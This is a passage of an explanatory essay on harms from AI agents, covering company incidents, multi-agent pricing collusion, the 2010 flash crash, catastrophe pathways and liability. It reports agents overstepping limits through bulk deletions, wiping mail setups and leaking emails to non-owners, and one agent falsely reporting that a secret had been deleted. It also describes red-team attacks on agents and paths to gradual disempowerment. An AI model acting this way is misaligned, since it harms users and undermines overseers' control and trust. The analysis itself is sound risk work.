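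Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured access role. It says the interruption affected one service, a cloud cost tracker, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. It also says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

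The two accounts agree about authority. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that this was a matter of access control rather than AI autonomy. That distinction is fair, since an agent can have too much access however closely people supervise it. But excess permissions only make a deletion possible. An engineer with the same role might have chosen a smaller repair, though the published accounts do not establish whether one would have. Amazon later required peer review for access to production systems, which limits what engineers and agents can do alone.

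The four-part test gives no clear answer for Kiro. There was no attacker, and neither account identifies a fault in the agent itself, but its instructions are not public. Programmers often delete and recreate test environments. If Amazon's engineers had been happy for Kiro to do this in tests, the case would closely resemble the batch refund, with an accepted habit repeated in a new setting where far more was at stake.

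A second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site, which had four severe incidents within a week in March 2026. One kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that an internal document first listed changes made with generative AI as a factor, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon replies that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

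If Amazon is right, the tool needed no authority over the shopping site, because the engineer who trusted its advice had that authority. Tighter permissions for the tool would then have changed nothing. Tighter limits on what one engineer could do might have helped, and Amazon accepts that its systems let the error have a broader impact than they should have. Whether the tool was faulty depends on a detail that Amazon has not published. If the tool accurately reported an outdated page, it had false information about its environment but was working properly. If it drew a conclusion the page did not support, it was faulty.

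Amazon's response is also in dispute. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, the company added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI. Amazon denies adding approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Roytburg cites an internal note, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

### Agents of Chaos

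Company accounts like these omit most of what an investigator would want to know. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues published *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which they deliberately gave agents excessive authority. They set up six named agents with OpenClaw, the program from the gym booking case. Four ran on the Kimi K2.5 model and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a memory made of text files, an email account and access to a chat server. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them.

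The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights. They had no tool restrictions and could rewrite their own operating instructions. The study deliberately had several people share an agent, against OpenClaw's security advice.

The agents had all this authority but showed little autonomy. Shapira and colleagues place them at the third of six levels of autonomy, where an agent can carry out a defined task but cannot reliably recognise when the task exceeds its competence. OpenClaw lets agents schedule tasks for themselves, but these agents rarely did and usually asked people for detailed instructions instead.

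In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash told it a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After more pressure, it offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved, and did so again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then wiped its local mail program and lost access to its email, and its owner had to reinstall everything by hand. Ash had reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the email provider's server.

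In another case, a different researcher complained to Ash about a lost email, claimed to be running out of time, and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash sent a file of 124 records with senders and subject lines, mostly for emails unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the contents, Ash sent the text of nine unrelated emails.

The email disclosure is a clear case of a confused deputy, because the researcher had no access to the mailbox and reached it through an agent that did. The wiped mail program shows a weakness in confirmation steps. Ash asked for confirmation twice before wiping the program, as a careful designer would want, but the person it asked had no right to approve the action.

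Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. Since the researchers were trying to cause trouble, neither case passes the four-part test. The study is more useful as evidence about authority. Ash ran in a virtual machine, which limited the harm it could do to its owner's machines, while an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default reach all of that computer's files, credentials and services.

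### Tasks, operations and outcomes

Ash's owner, PocketOS and Amazon all had people nearby who could have objected. Huang (2026) explains why this is often not enough to prevent harm in a student essay, *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*. People authorise tasks, which they describe in ordinary language, while systems authorise operations, such as running a command or opening a database. Neither kind of authorisation covers outcomes, where harm occurs. A record could show that a user approved 47 operations in a row without indicating what they would lead to.

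The wholesale refunds fit this description. The retailer authorised the agent to settle complaints, and the payment system authorised each refund, but nobody authorised a loss of $336,000 in two weeks. To control the outcome, the retailer could cap total wholesale refunds at, say, $2,000 a day. This would limit the loss to $28,000 over 14 days, however many claims came in, but it would also delay honest refunds on days when claims exceeded the cap.

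Huang's account works less well for the PocketOS case, where a single operation did all the damage. If Railway's interface had required a person to confirm that operation, the database would probably have survived, even without a theory of outcomes.

Huang also proposes a test, drawn from a Google DeepMind framework, under which an instruction grants a licence rather than defines a task if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome. Nearly all work with agents is licensed under this test, because the requirement gap means people can seldom specify everything they want. The test is probably too strict to be practical. A deployer can still rule out some outcomes, as with the ceiling on refunds, without being able to describe a good one.

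An agent can also lose track of a limit that exists only as an instruction. In one of Huang's examples, a researcher at Meta told her agent to suggest which emails to delete and to take no action until she said so. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Stop commands from her phone had no effect, and she had to end the process by hand. Crane likewise concludes from PocketOS that instructions to a model are advisory, and that the token system and the interface that carries out deletions must therefore enforce the limits.

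### The six agencies' advice

The guidance of May 2026 comes from the cyber security authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, together with two American agencies, CISA and the NSA. It groups the risks of agents into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its function needs, or someone takes over its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** for example, a system checks permissions once at start-up and keeps relying on that answer after it should have expired.
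- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, such as switching off security updates because restarts would reduce a server's uptime.
- **Structure:** an error spreads through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** long chains of decisions and scattered logs make it hard to establish what caused an action.

The agencies mainly advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Each agent should have its own identity, with credentials that expire when the job is done. Systems should check authorisation at every request, and agents should not be able to change their own privileges or edit their logs. People should approve high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The agencies want organisations to put reversibility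 and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

Several of these measures would have helped PocketOS, whose token was long-lived, had more authority than it needed and was stored in a file the agent could read. Most of the agencies' scenarios involve an attacker, but limits on authority work whatever the cause of the harm. A $500 limit, for example, applies equally to a fraudster, a malfunctioning model and an honest wholesale buyer.

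The advice to stick to low-risk tasks is harder to follow than it looks, because a task like refunding kettles can stop being low-risk when the customers change. A deployer therefore has to reassess the task's risk whenever the setting changes. The guidance is also based on expert judgement and includes no measurements of how much each precaution reduces harm.

### What narrow authority costs

Companies buy agents to save work, and an agent that has to ask about everything important may not save much. Crane could have avoided the episode by keeping the agent away from any real system, but he would have had to do more of the work himself.

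If household refunds stay below $500, the refund agent's limit sends the clerk 40 of the 440 daily claims, or about 9%, although those account for roughly 95% of the money. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes just under seven hours, so the limit takes only about one clerk's working day and prevents an expected loss of $23,000.

A programming agent's authority is harder to limit, because nobody knows in advance which files and commands a repair will require. A developer who has to approve every command will be tempted to approve them all. It may be better to leave the agent's authority broad and make its actions reversible. With Railway's 48-hour delay, an agent can still delete a volume, but a person can get it back. This approach works for deleted data, but the disclosure of an email can't be undone, and money can only sometimes be recovered.

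Approval is a weak safeguard if the person doesn't read what they approve. The closest figures are about checking AI-written code. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software and so has an interest in the result. While 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's recorded history). James Andersen, an analyst quoted in the same article, blames pressure to deliver faster. Approving an agent's action differs from reviewing code, and a clerk with 40 claims may be more careful than a developer with hundreds of changes. Still, the survey suggests that distrusting AI's work isn't enough to make people always check it.

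If the clerk passes half of the mistaken wholesale claims without reading them, the retailer's estimated loss rises from $1,000 to $12,500 a day, or $175,000 over 14 days. The limit then saves only half as much as first estimated.

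## Harm from many agents acting correctly, and whether it could be catastrophic

A limit on what one agent can pay out does little to prevent harm that several agents cause together. Suppose the invented retailer runs four agents that can each take 10% off a household order. One deals with new subscribers, one settles complaints, one clears old stock and one matches competitors' prices. A $40 kettle that cost the retailer $27 still sells at a profit after any three of these discounts. A customer who collects all four pays $26.24, so the retailer loses 76 cents. Every agent kept to its limit, so reviewing any one of them would have found nothing to correct.

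### What makes a harm emergent

The loss on the kettle is an emergent harm, meaning one that comes from a combination of steps, agents or systems and appears in none of them alone. The retailer could check this by running each of the four agents alone. If none of them loses money that way but the four together do, the harm is emergent.

People also use "emergent" to mean unexpected, but what is unexpected depends on the observer. A rush-hour traffic jam is emergent because no single car causes it, even though drivers expect it. The key-value store that kept no data surprised its reviewer, but it was not emergent, because the problem lay in a single program and the reviewer found it by reading the code.

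Testing each agent more thoroughly can reveal a surprise, but it misses an emergent harm because every agent passes. Reid and colleagues conclude that governance has to cover the whole system of interacting agents, not just each agent separately. Leveson's point that accidents can happen without a broken part applies here, with agents as the parts.

### Acceptable steps that add up

Small omissions can build up in much the same way as the four discounts did when multiplied together. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney and two nights in a nearby hotel. The chatbot passes on an accurate request to a booking agent but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right. The contractor ends up with a business-class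 ticket from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues recommend using a form with named fields for such handoffs, so that an empty field stops the booking. They cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between the agents.

The agents can belong to different companies. Big Medium, a design consultancy, gives the example of Wikipedia, whose servers strain when AI companies' crawlers gather training data from them, although one crawler adds little load. The retailer could prevent its losses with a rule that no kettle sells for less than $27, because it owns all four discount agents, but nobody owns all the crawlers and could set a similar rule for them.

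### Two booksellers on Amazon

Agents can also react to each other's outputs. The clearest case involves two pricing programs far simpler than a language model.

In spring 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes finding two new copies on Amazon, each for well over a million dollars. He watched the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684:

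price after n rounds = starting price × 1.2684ⁿ

These figures agree closely with the prices people saw. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's price at the first sighting as $2,198,177.95. Starting from there, the two rules produce the following:

| Rounds after the first sighting | Price calculated from the rules | Price Eisen reported |
|---|---|---|
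| 1 | $2,788,233 | Nearly $2.8 million |
| 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

After ten rounds the calculation is off by only $41, about what rounding the multipliers would produce. A book that started at $100 would pass $23 million after 52 rounds. Eisen did not know the original price, but if it was near $100 and the rules ran once a day, the spiral had lasted about seven weeks.

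Both rules made some commercial sense. Profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen suspects that bordeebook did not have a copy and so would have needed to charge enough to buy one elsewhere and still make a profit. Either rule would have been harmless against a competitor who set prices by hand. Prices kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. If both sellers had used a multiplier of 0.9983, prices would have halved in about 200 rounds.

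Neither program had an upper limit, and a limit in either one would have stopped the climb. The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. No buyer is known to have paid millions for the book, so the case is evidence for the mechanism but not for large losses. According to Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon*, daily updates kept the spiral from getting further out of control. At one round a minute, the climb from $100 to $23 million would take less than an hour.

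### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Feedback at a similar speed occurred in the American financial markets on 6 May 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The markets' two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of their report.

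Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. Offers to buy E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it already held. The regulators did not name the company, but Mother Jones (2010) identifies it as Waddell & Reed.

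The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's total trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the whole sale took 20 minutes. For an earlier large sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, time and volume, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

In a calm market, heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, so volume is a reasonable guide to how fast one can sell, but on 6 May it was a bad guide. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, bought many of the first contracts the selling program sold, then resold them to reduce their holdings. Their trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster. With few other buyers, the high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds but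 adding only about 200 to their holdings.

A simplified calculation shows when such a loop grows. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to m trades in the next minute, and the program responds by selling another 0.09 × m contracts. If m is above about 11, each round of sales is larger than the last because 0.09 × m exceeds 1, as the product of the multipliers did when the book price grew. The effect dies out if m is only 5.

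The E-Mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

Individual shares went through a separate crisis. Many trading firms had set their programs to pause after a sharp price movement so that staff could investigate. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but so many firms paused or withdrew together that there was no real buyer or seller for some orders. These orders matched "stub quotes", placeholder prices that nobody expects to trade at, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator later cancelled the trades that were 60% or more away from earlier prices, over 20,000 in all.

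The selling program did what the company had set it to do, but it may still fail the four-part test for acting as designed. The company's earlier sale had used programs that considered price, so perhaps nobody had accepted a sale based on volume alone. Other explanations of the crash include deliberate market manipulation.

### Many copies of one model

The trading firms' pauses did damage because many firms had similar rules. Agents that different businesses build on the same language model may be much more alike than those rules were. Reid and colleagues note that the same flaw can then appear throughout a population of agents, while human employees would make different mistakes.

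Suppose 1,000 retailers each run a refund agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of mishandling a new type of claim. If the agents err independently, about 10 retailers will have a problem, and the chance that 100 or more will is practically zero. If the agents are identical, there is a 99% chance that no retailer has a problem and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 10 retailers either way, but correlated errors make widespread failure far more likely, and the risk of catastrophe depends on that extreme case rather than on the average.

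Harm is emergent when it depends on many agents acting at the same time. For example, 1,000 purchasing agents might read a report of a fire risk and cancel their orders with the same kettle manufacturer on the same morning. Any one retailer could defend its cancellation as prudent, but together the cancellations could bankrupt a manufacturer whose kettles turn out to be safe. By contrast, if 1,000 copies of an agent pay the same wrong refund, the harm is not emergent, because each refund is a loss by itself.

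Using different models reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of this agreement would arise by chance on questions with few possible answers, but a company that checks one model's answers against another's would still miss many of the errors they share. Letting agents discuss a question before they vote can make shared errors more common, because developers train models to be agreeable and agents tend to move towards what looks like the majority view.

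### High prices without an agreement

Experiments with pricing algorithms suggest that deployers can gain from some kinds of emergent harm, whereas nobody gained from the book's price or from the flash crash as a whole.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated firms that repeatedly set prices using Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. If one cut its price, the others responded with low prices for a while and then gradually raised them again, which made undercutting unprofitable.

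Q-learning takes a long time to train, which made some economists doubt that firms would use it to set prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested language-model agents, which need no such training. Each agent set prices for one firm, saw its own sales and every firm's past prices, and was instructed to maximise long-term profit. Nothing in the instructions suggested colluding or avoiding price wars, and the agents were not told that their competitors were computers. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

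The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Prices were too high under both, but under the first, profits came close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues also restarted runs from an earlier point and replaced the agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. Prices then rose substantially, which is fairly good evidence that reasoning about price wars contributed to the high prices. A revision from August 2026 reports that the results hold with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

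The agents in these experiments mostly resembled each other, but real competitors may not. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, because an agent that puts less weight on future profit has more reason to undercut the others today.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that the outcome depends on how firms deploy the model. In the market it studied, goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings of standard learning algorithms had settled near the competitive price. Language-model agents that set one price every round, based on the full history of all prices, kept prices high when they competed with each other. Other language-model agents acted only every 25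 rounds, based on a summary of past results. They gave a probability to each price in a range, and the system used those probabilities to draw a price for each round. These agents moved towards the competitive price. In some mixed markets, one agent held a high price and the other regularly undercut it, but both prices stayed well above cost.

The version that acts every 25 rounds is also much cheaper to run because it calls the language model less often. A firm could therefore choose it to save computing costs without realising that the choice also affects what customers pay. Bichler and colleagues advise competition authorities to examine such deployment decisions as well as the model and its instructions.

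All of these results come from simulated markets. In real markets, pricing programs are common on Amazon's marketplace, according to *Institutional AI* (2026). Fish and colleagues report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. They also cite a study in which markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. The software may have raised the markups, or firms with growing markups may have been more likely to buy it.

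An agent that succeeds in maximising profit has done what its deployer wanted. Customers pay too much, but may never find out what the competitive price would have been. The booksellers had good reason to correct their programs, but a firm with high prices and high profits has little reason to look for a problem.

### What a deployer can still control

Who is able to correct an interaction depends on who governs the agents in it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds all the agents. The examples in the last column are new:

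| Tier | Who governs | What the deployer loses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | No formal control, though its staff may not keep up with the agents | The retailer's four discount agents |
| Federated | Several organisations share a set of rules | The power to inspect, change or stop the other organisations' agents | The retailer's pricing agent on a marketplace, among competitors' agents |
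| Open | Nobody governs the whole | Common rules as well, and often any assurance of who runs the other agent | A claim from an unknown buyer's agent on the open internet |

The retailer could easily misjudge its tier. It might think of its refund agent as entirely its own, but if a wholesale buyer uses an agent to file claims, the two agents form a system that neither company fully governs. The retailer might not notice, because the buyer's agent writes the same sort of message as a person.

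Reid and colleagues devised the tiers for language-model agents, but the older cases fit the federated tier quite well. Neither bookseller could change the other's pricing rule, though either could have capped its own price, and Amazon could have capped both. No trading firm could stop the others from selling, but the exchange could halt them all for five seconds, and nobody in the open tier has a comparable power.

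Most companies had not yet set up networks of agents by the middle of 2026. The firms Reid and colleagues consulted often had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose, apart from coding tools that split a task among helper agents.

### From large losses to catastrophe

A flash crash is serious, but it is a long way from a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets out the steps between them as a chain, in which each arrow needs its own evidence:

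hazard → real-world effects → large-scale spread → failed intervention → civilisation-scale catastrophe → failed recovery → existential outcome

An existential outcome here means human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, or a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. A civilisation-scale catastrophe could happen without any of these. The flash crash spread on a large scale before intervention stopped it.

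The chance of every step in a chain happening falls quickly as the chain gets longer. If each of the six arrows had a 50% chance of holding once the previous one had, a hazard would lead to an existential outcome about 1.6% of the time. At 10% each, the chance would be one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper gives no probability. It also warns that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. A failure that breaks one can then break the other, so the chances can't be multiplied as if the steps were independent.

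The argument that agents acting as designed could cause a catastrophe depends mainly on four premises: agents gain authority over vital systems, their errors are correlated, they act faster than people can correct them, and some of the effects are permanent.

### Authority over vital systems

Agents have begun to work on infrastructure. Reid and colleagues mention a trial at Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, in which agents detect an unplanned outage and move critical network applications to working hardware by themselves. Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, offers an agent that responds to incidents across an organisation's systems.

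A trial does not mean that agents are about to run power grids. Agents do best at programming, where software can check the results and errors show up quickly. In many vital systems a plan is much harder to check, which gives their operators a practical reason to hold back from using agents, on top of the six agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk work.

However, the flash crash suggests that agents could disrupt a vital system without anyone giving them control of all of it. The mutual fund company had only an ordinary customer's right to sell, and the damage came from how other traders' programs reacted. Likewise, thousands of agents with permission to buy electricity, move deposits or reorder medicine could together greatly affect a system that none of them controls. This makes the premise more plausible than it looks from a list of what individual agents are allowed to do.

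### Correlated errors

When two models both err, they agree 60% of the time, which supports this premise. So does the prospect of many organisations renting the same few models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that failures may become correlated because institutions share infrastructure and decision procedures.

The pricing experiments, however, suggest that agents on the same model may often behave differently in different companies. Fish and colleagues changed prices considerably by changing a few lines of instructions, and Bichler and colleagues got high or competitive prices depending on how the agents received information and responded. Similarly, a thousand retailers with different refund rules would probably not all pay the same bad claim.

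This variety helps against mistakes that depend on a company's own instructions, but it does little about an error that every copy learned in training or a faulty data source they all use. Kim and colleagues compared answers to test questions, but comparing the actions of deployed agents in the same way would be more informative.

### Speed

Agents can do a lot of damage before anyone reacts, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed. According to Reid and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is backed by more than 30 countries, found that agent failures pose distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to intervene, and that interactions between agents add more risks. Adding reviewers may not help much if every new agent adds decisions to check and messages to follow.

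*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses the general worry as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control is what people and institutions can do to understand, restrict and interrupt them. Neither has an agreed unit, so nobody can currently calculate the gap between them. The paper cautions that a growing gap does not prove that control has become inadequate, since existing safeguards may be stronger than needed.

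Safeguards can be automatic too. The five-second halt in E-Mini trading worked, even though no person could have assessed the market in that time. Power grids have protective devices that disconnect an overloaded line in a fraction of a second.

Such circuit breakers work best under conditions that many systems lack. The exchange had a single number to watch, the price, and could pause trading fairly safely. A hospital cannot stop treating patients for five minutes while its agents reset, and no obvious number would show that its agents are giving the wrong priority to thousands of referrals. Breakers can also make things worse. The pauses at individual trading firms helped cause the crisis in shares, and disconnecting a power line moves its load onto other lines, which may then fail. The breakers that should have halted the whole stock market did not trigger on 6 May.

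Speed therefore matters most where nobody has worked out in advance what to measure and how to stop safely.

### Effects that cannot be undone

The exchanges could cancel trades because trades are records, and the booksellers could enter new prices. Other effects are permanent, such as a death, the extinction of a species or the publication of a secret. An agent that works only with records can still contribute to such effects, for example by cancelling an order for medicine that a patient needed that week.

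This premise is true of individual harms but much harder to establish for a whole civilisation, a distinction that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* draws carefully. Human populations live in many places and under different conditions, and some could probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct has to explain why attempts to intervene, survive and adapt would all fail. A financial collapse or a regional war would not be enough to show that.

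### Whether accidents prompt repair

The argument as a whole is also open to the objection that accidents usually lead people to fix what caused them, so a series of small failures should make a large one less likely. On 10 June, five weeks after the flash crash, the SEC approved new circuit breakers that paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. In September the SEC extended them to more securities.

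This is a strong objection to the idea that harms like the batch refund will grow until they become catastrophic. The objection holds only if people notice the harm, have a reason to fix it and still have the means to fix it. The SEC met all three conditions. The first two may not hold when profit-maximising agents keep prices high, because customers cannot easily see the harm and the deployers benefit from it. The third would not hold if a first accident destroyed the means of repair, but neither the bookseller case nor the flash crash came close to that.

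The evidence therefore makes a fast, expensive but recoverable failure of many agents quite plausible, at least where they share a market or a network. It gives much less support to a permanent catastrophe that starts with a sudden accident, because it doesn't show how the failure could spread too fast for every automatic safeguard and then also prevent recovery.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes another route, which is less open to the objection because it needs no accident. Institutions hand over more and more important decisions to AI systems, and people gradually lose meaningful influence over them until they have no realistic way to regain it. Each transfer could be an improvement by the standards of whoever approves it, so individually acceptable steps would add up to harm on the largest possible scale. The paper stresses that delegation alone does not lead to this outcome,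 because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

Keeping these options takes more than a legal right to switch an agent off. If the retailer's wholesale staff left after the agent took over their claims, the retailer could still switch the agent off, but it might have nobody left who knows how to settle a claim for 500 kettles.

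## What creators could have anticipated, and who answers for the rest

The retailer opened wholesale accounts without asking the wholesale staff about batch claims, so it could later say truthfully that nobody on the project had anticipated the $15,000 refund. Whether that excuses anyone depends on what "not anticipated" means.

### Three senses of "unanticipated"

People use the word for at least three situations:

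- **Unpredicted:** nobody responsible for the agent had the harm in mind, however hard or little they had looked.
- **Unforeseeable:** nobody could reasonably have expected the harm, even after asking every question a careful person in their position would ask.
- **Foreseeable in kind:** nobody predicted the particular event, but people could have predicted that something of the sort would happen.

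Nobody predicted the batch claim, but a problem of that kind was foreseeable. Anyone could have predicted that wholesale orders differ from household ones, and that was reason enough to ask the wholesale staff before switching the agent on.

The idea of a foreseeable kind of harm can be stretched to cover every harm, because something always goes wrong eventually. A prediction is useful if it leads people to a particular question, test or limit. Predicting that wholesale orders are different gives people a reason to ask the wholesale staff, while predicting that the agent may make mistakes justifies little more than a general cap on payments. Hindsight also distorts judgements about what was foreseeable, because once the money is lost, the one question that would have prevented the loss is easy to pick out from the hundreds that would not have helped.

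A harm might be unforeseeable if, two years after the agent's launch, a court ruled for the first time that a seller who refunds an appliance admits it was dangerous. The appliance refunds the agent had already issued would then be evidence against the retailer, and no sensible inquiry at launch would have revealed that risk.

Few of the real cases were unforeseeable, and even the gym booking was a foreseeable kind of harm. Three months before the story broke, ASD published guidance that warned of agents reaching an objective through loopholes. A day after the story broke, ASD wrote that it illustrated risks described in that guidance. Nobody could have predicted which gym would be involved or who would lose a place, but a developer who had read the guidance had reason to test what a booking agent does when a class is full.

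Harms that are each unlikely can still be foreseeable as a group. Suppose a careful team leaves 200 possible problems unexamined because each has only a 1% chance of occurring. If the problems are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The team can therefore expect at least one problem and set money aside for it, even without knowing which one it will be.

### Half of the knowledge each

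Developers and deployers can each argue that they knew too little to predict a harm on their own. Gardhouse and colleagues write that a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular environment. The deployer knows the environment but cannot see how training shaped the model.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, describes how HubSpot and its customers jointly create agents with Breeze, a product that lets companies build their own by filling in templates. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use its customers will find, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model, which comes from OpenAI.

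Sometimes, therefore, two companies could foresee a harm only by combining what they know. Suppose the refund agent's supplier knows from its tests that the model treats each line of an order as one item, and the retailer knows that a wholesale order puts 500 kettles on one line. Neither fact looks harmful by itself, but someone who knew both could predict the refund.

The argument explains the companies' ignorance but only partly excuses it, because they could share what they knew. The supplier could list the conditions under which it tested the agent, and the retailer could tell the supplier that it was about to add wholesale customers. The division of knowledge excuses the supplier much more than the retailer, which hardly needed the supplier's information in this case because its own staff knew the custom and it had set the refund limit itself.

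This excuse is also weaker for some developers than for others. OpenAI, for example, controls both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent and, according to Staufer and colleagues, can see the context in which people use it.

### Tests that nobody ran or nobody published

A sceptic could reply that "unforeseen" is often a polite word for "untested". American negligence law has a rough formula for this, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

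B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If an hour with the wholesale staff costs $100 and the loss is about $15,000, skipping the conversation is careless whenever the chance of such a claim exceeds about 0.7%. The real chance was surely far higher, since buyers who open a few cartons and report the batch are nothing unusual.

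The formula is less helpful before the harm occurs. Nobody can assign a probability to a harm they have not thought of, and 300 questions at $100 each would cost twice as much as the loss. The sceptic is therefore right about tests for foreseeable kinds of harm, but much less right about other tests.

Outsiders can't easily tell which tests developers run. Staufer and colleagues collected public information on the 30 agents up to the end of 2025 and gave the companies four weeks to correct it. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model it runs on. Nine had published capability scores.

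Across eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, information was missing in 66% of cases for agents that automate company workflows, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Suppliers of tools for building agents also tend to leave safeguards to the customer. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), covered 67 systems and also found little information about safety, but the agents in the two editions were selected differently, so comparing them does not show a trend.

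The 25 developers may well have tested their agents without publishing the results, but these figures do mean that most deployers cannot check what the developer knows about its agent. Even published results would not have resolved the refund case, because no supplier's general tests would have covered how this retailer settles batch claims.

### Purpose and misuse in the AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" is the use that its provider, roughly its developer, describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. Providers of high-risk systems must consider both this purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

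Misuse in this sense does not require bad intent. A retailer that buys an agent to handle household refunds and uses it on wholesale accounts is misusing it, even if it acts in good faith. The provider cannot avoid the rule by showing that it never thought of this possibility, so the rule covers much of the misuse whose general type was foreseeable.

However, most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as safety components of regulated products and systems for employment, education or essential services. An agent that refunds kettles would probably fall outside them. Providers of general-purpose agents might try to avoid these duties simply by disclaiming high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft European Commission guidelines, published in May 2026, would make this harder by requiring providers to exclude such uses explicitly across their instructions,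 contracts and terms. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if those materials showed that high-risk uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

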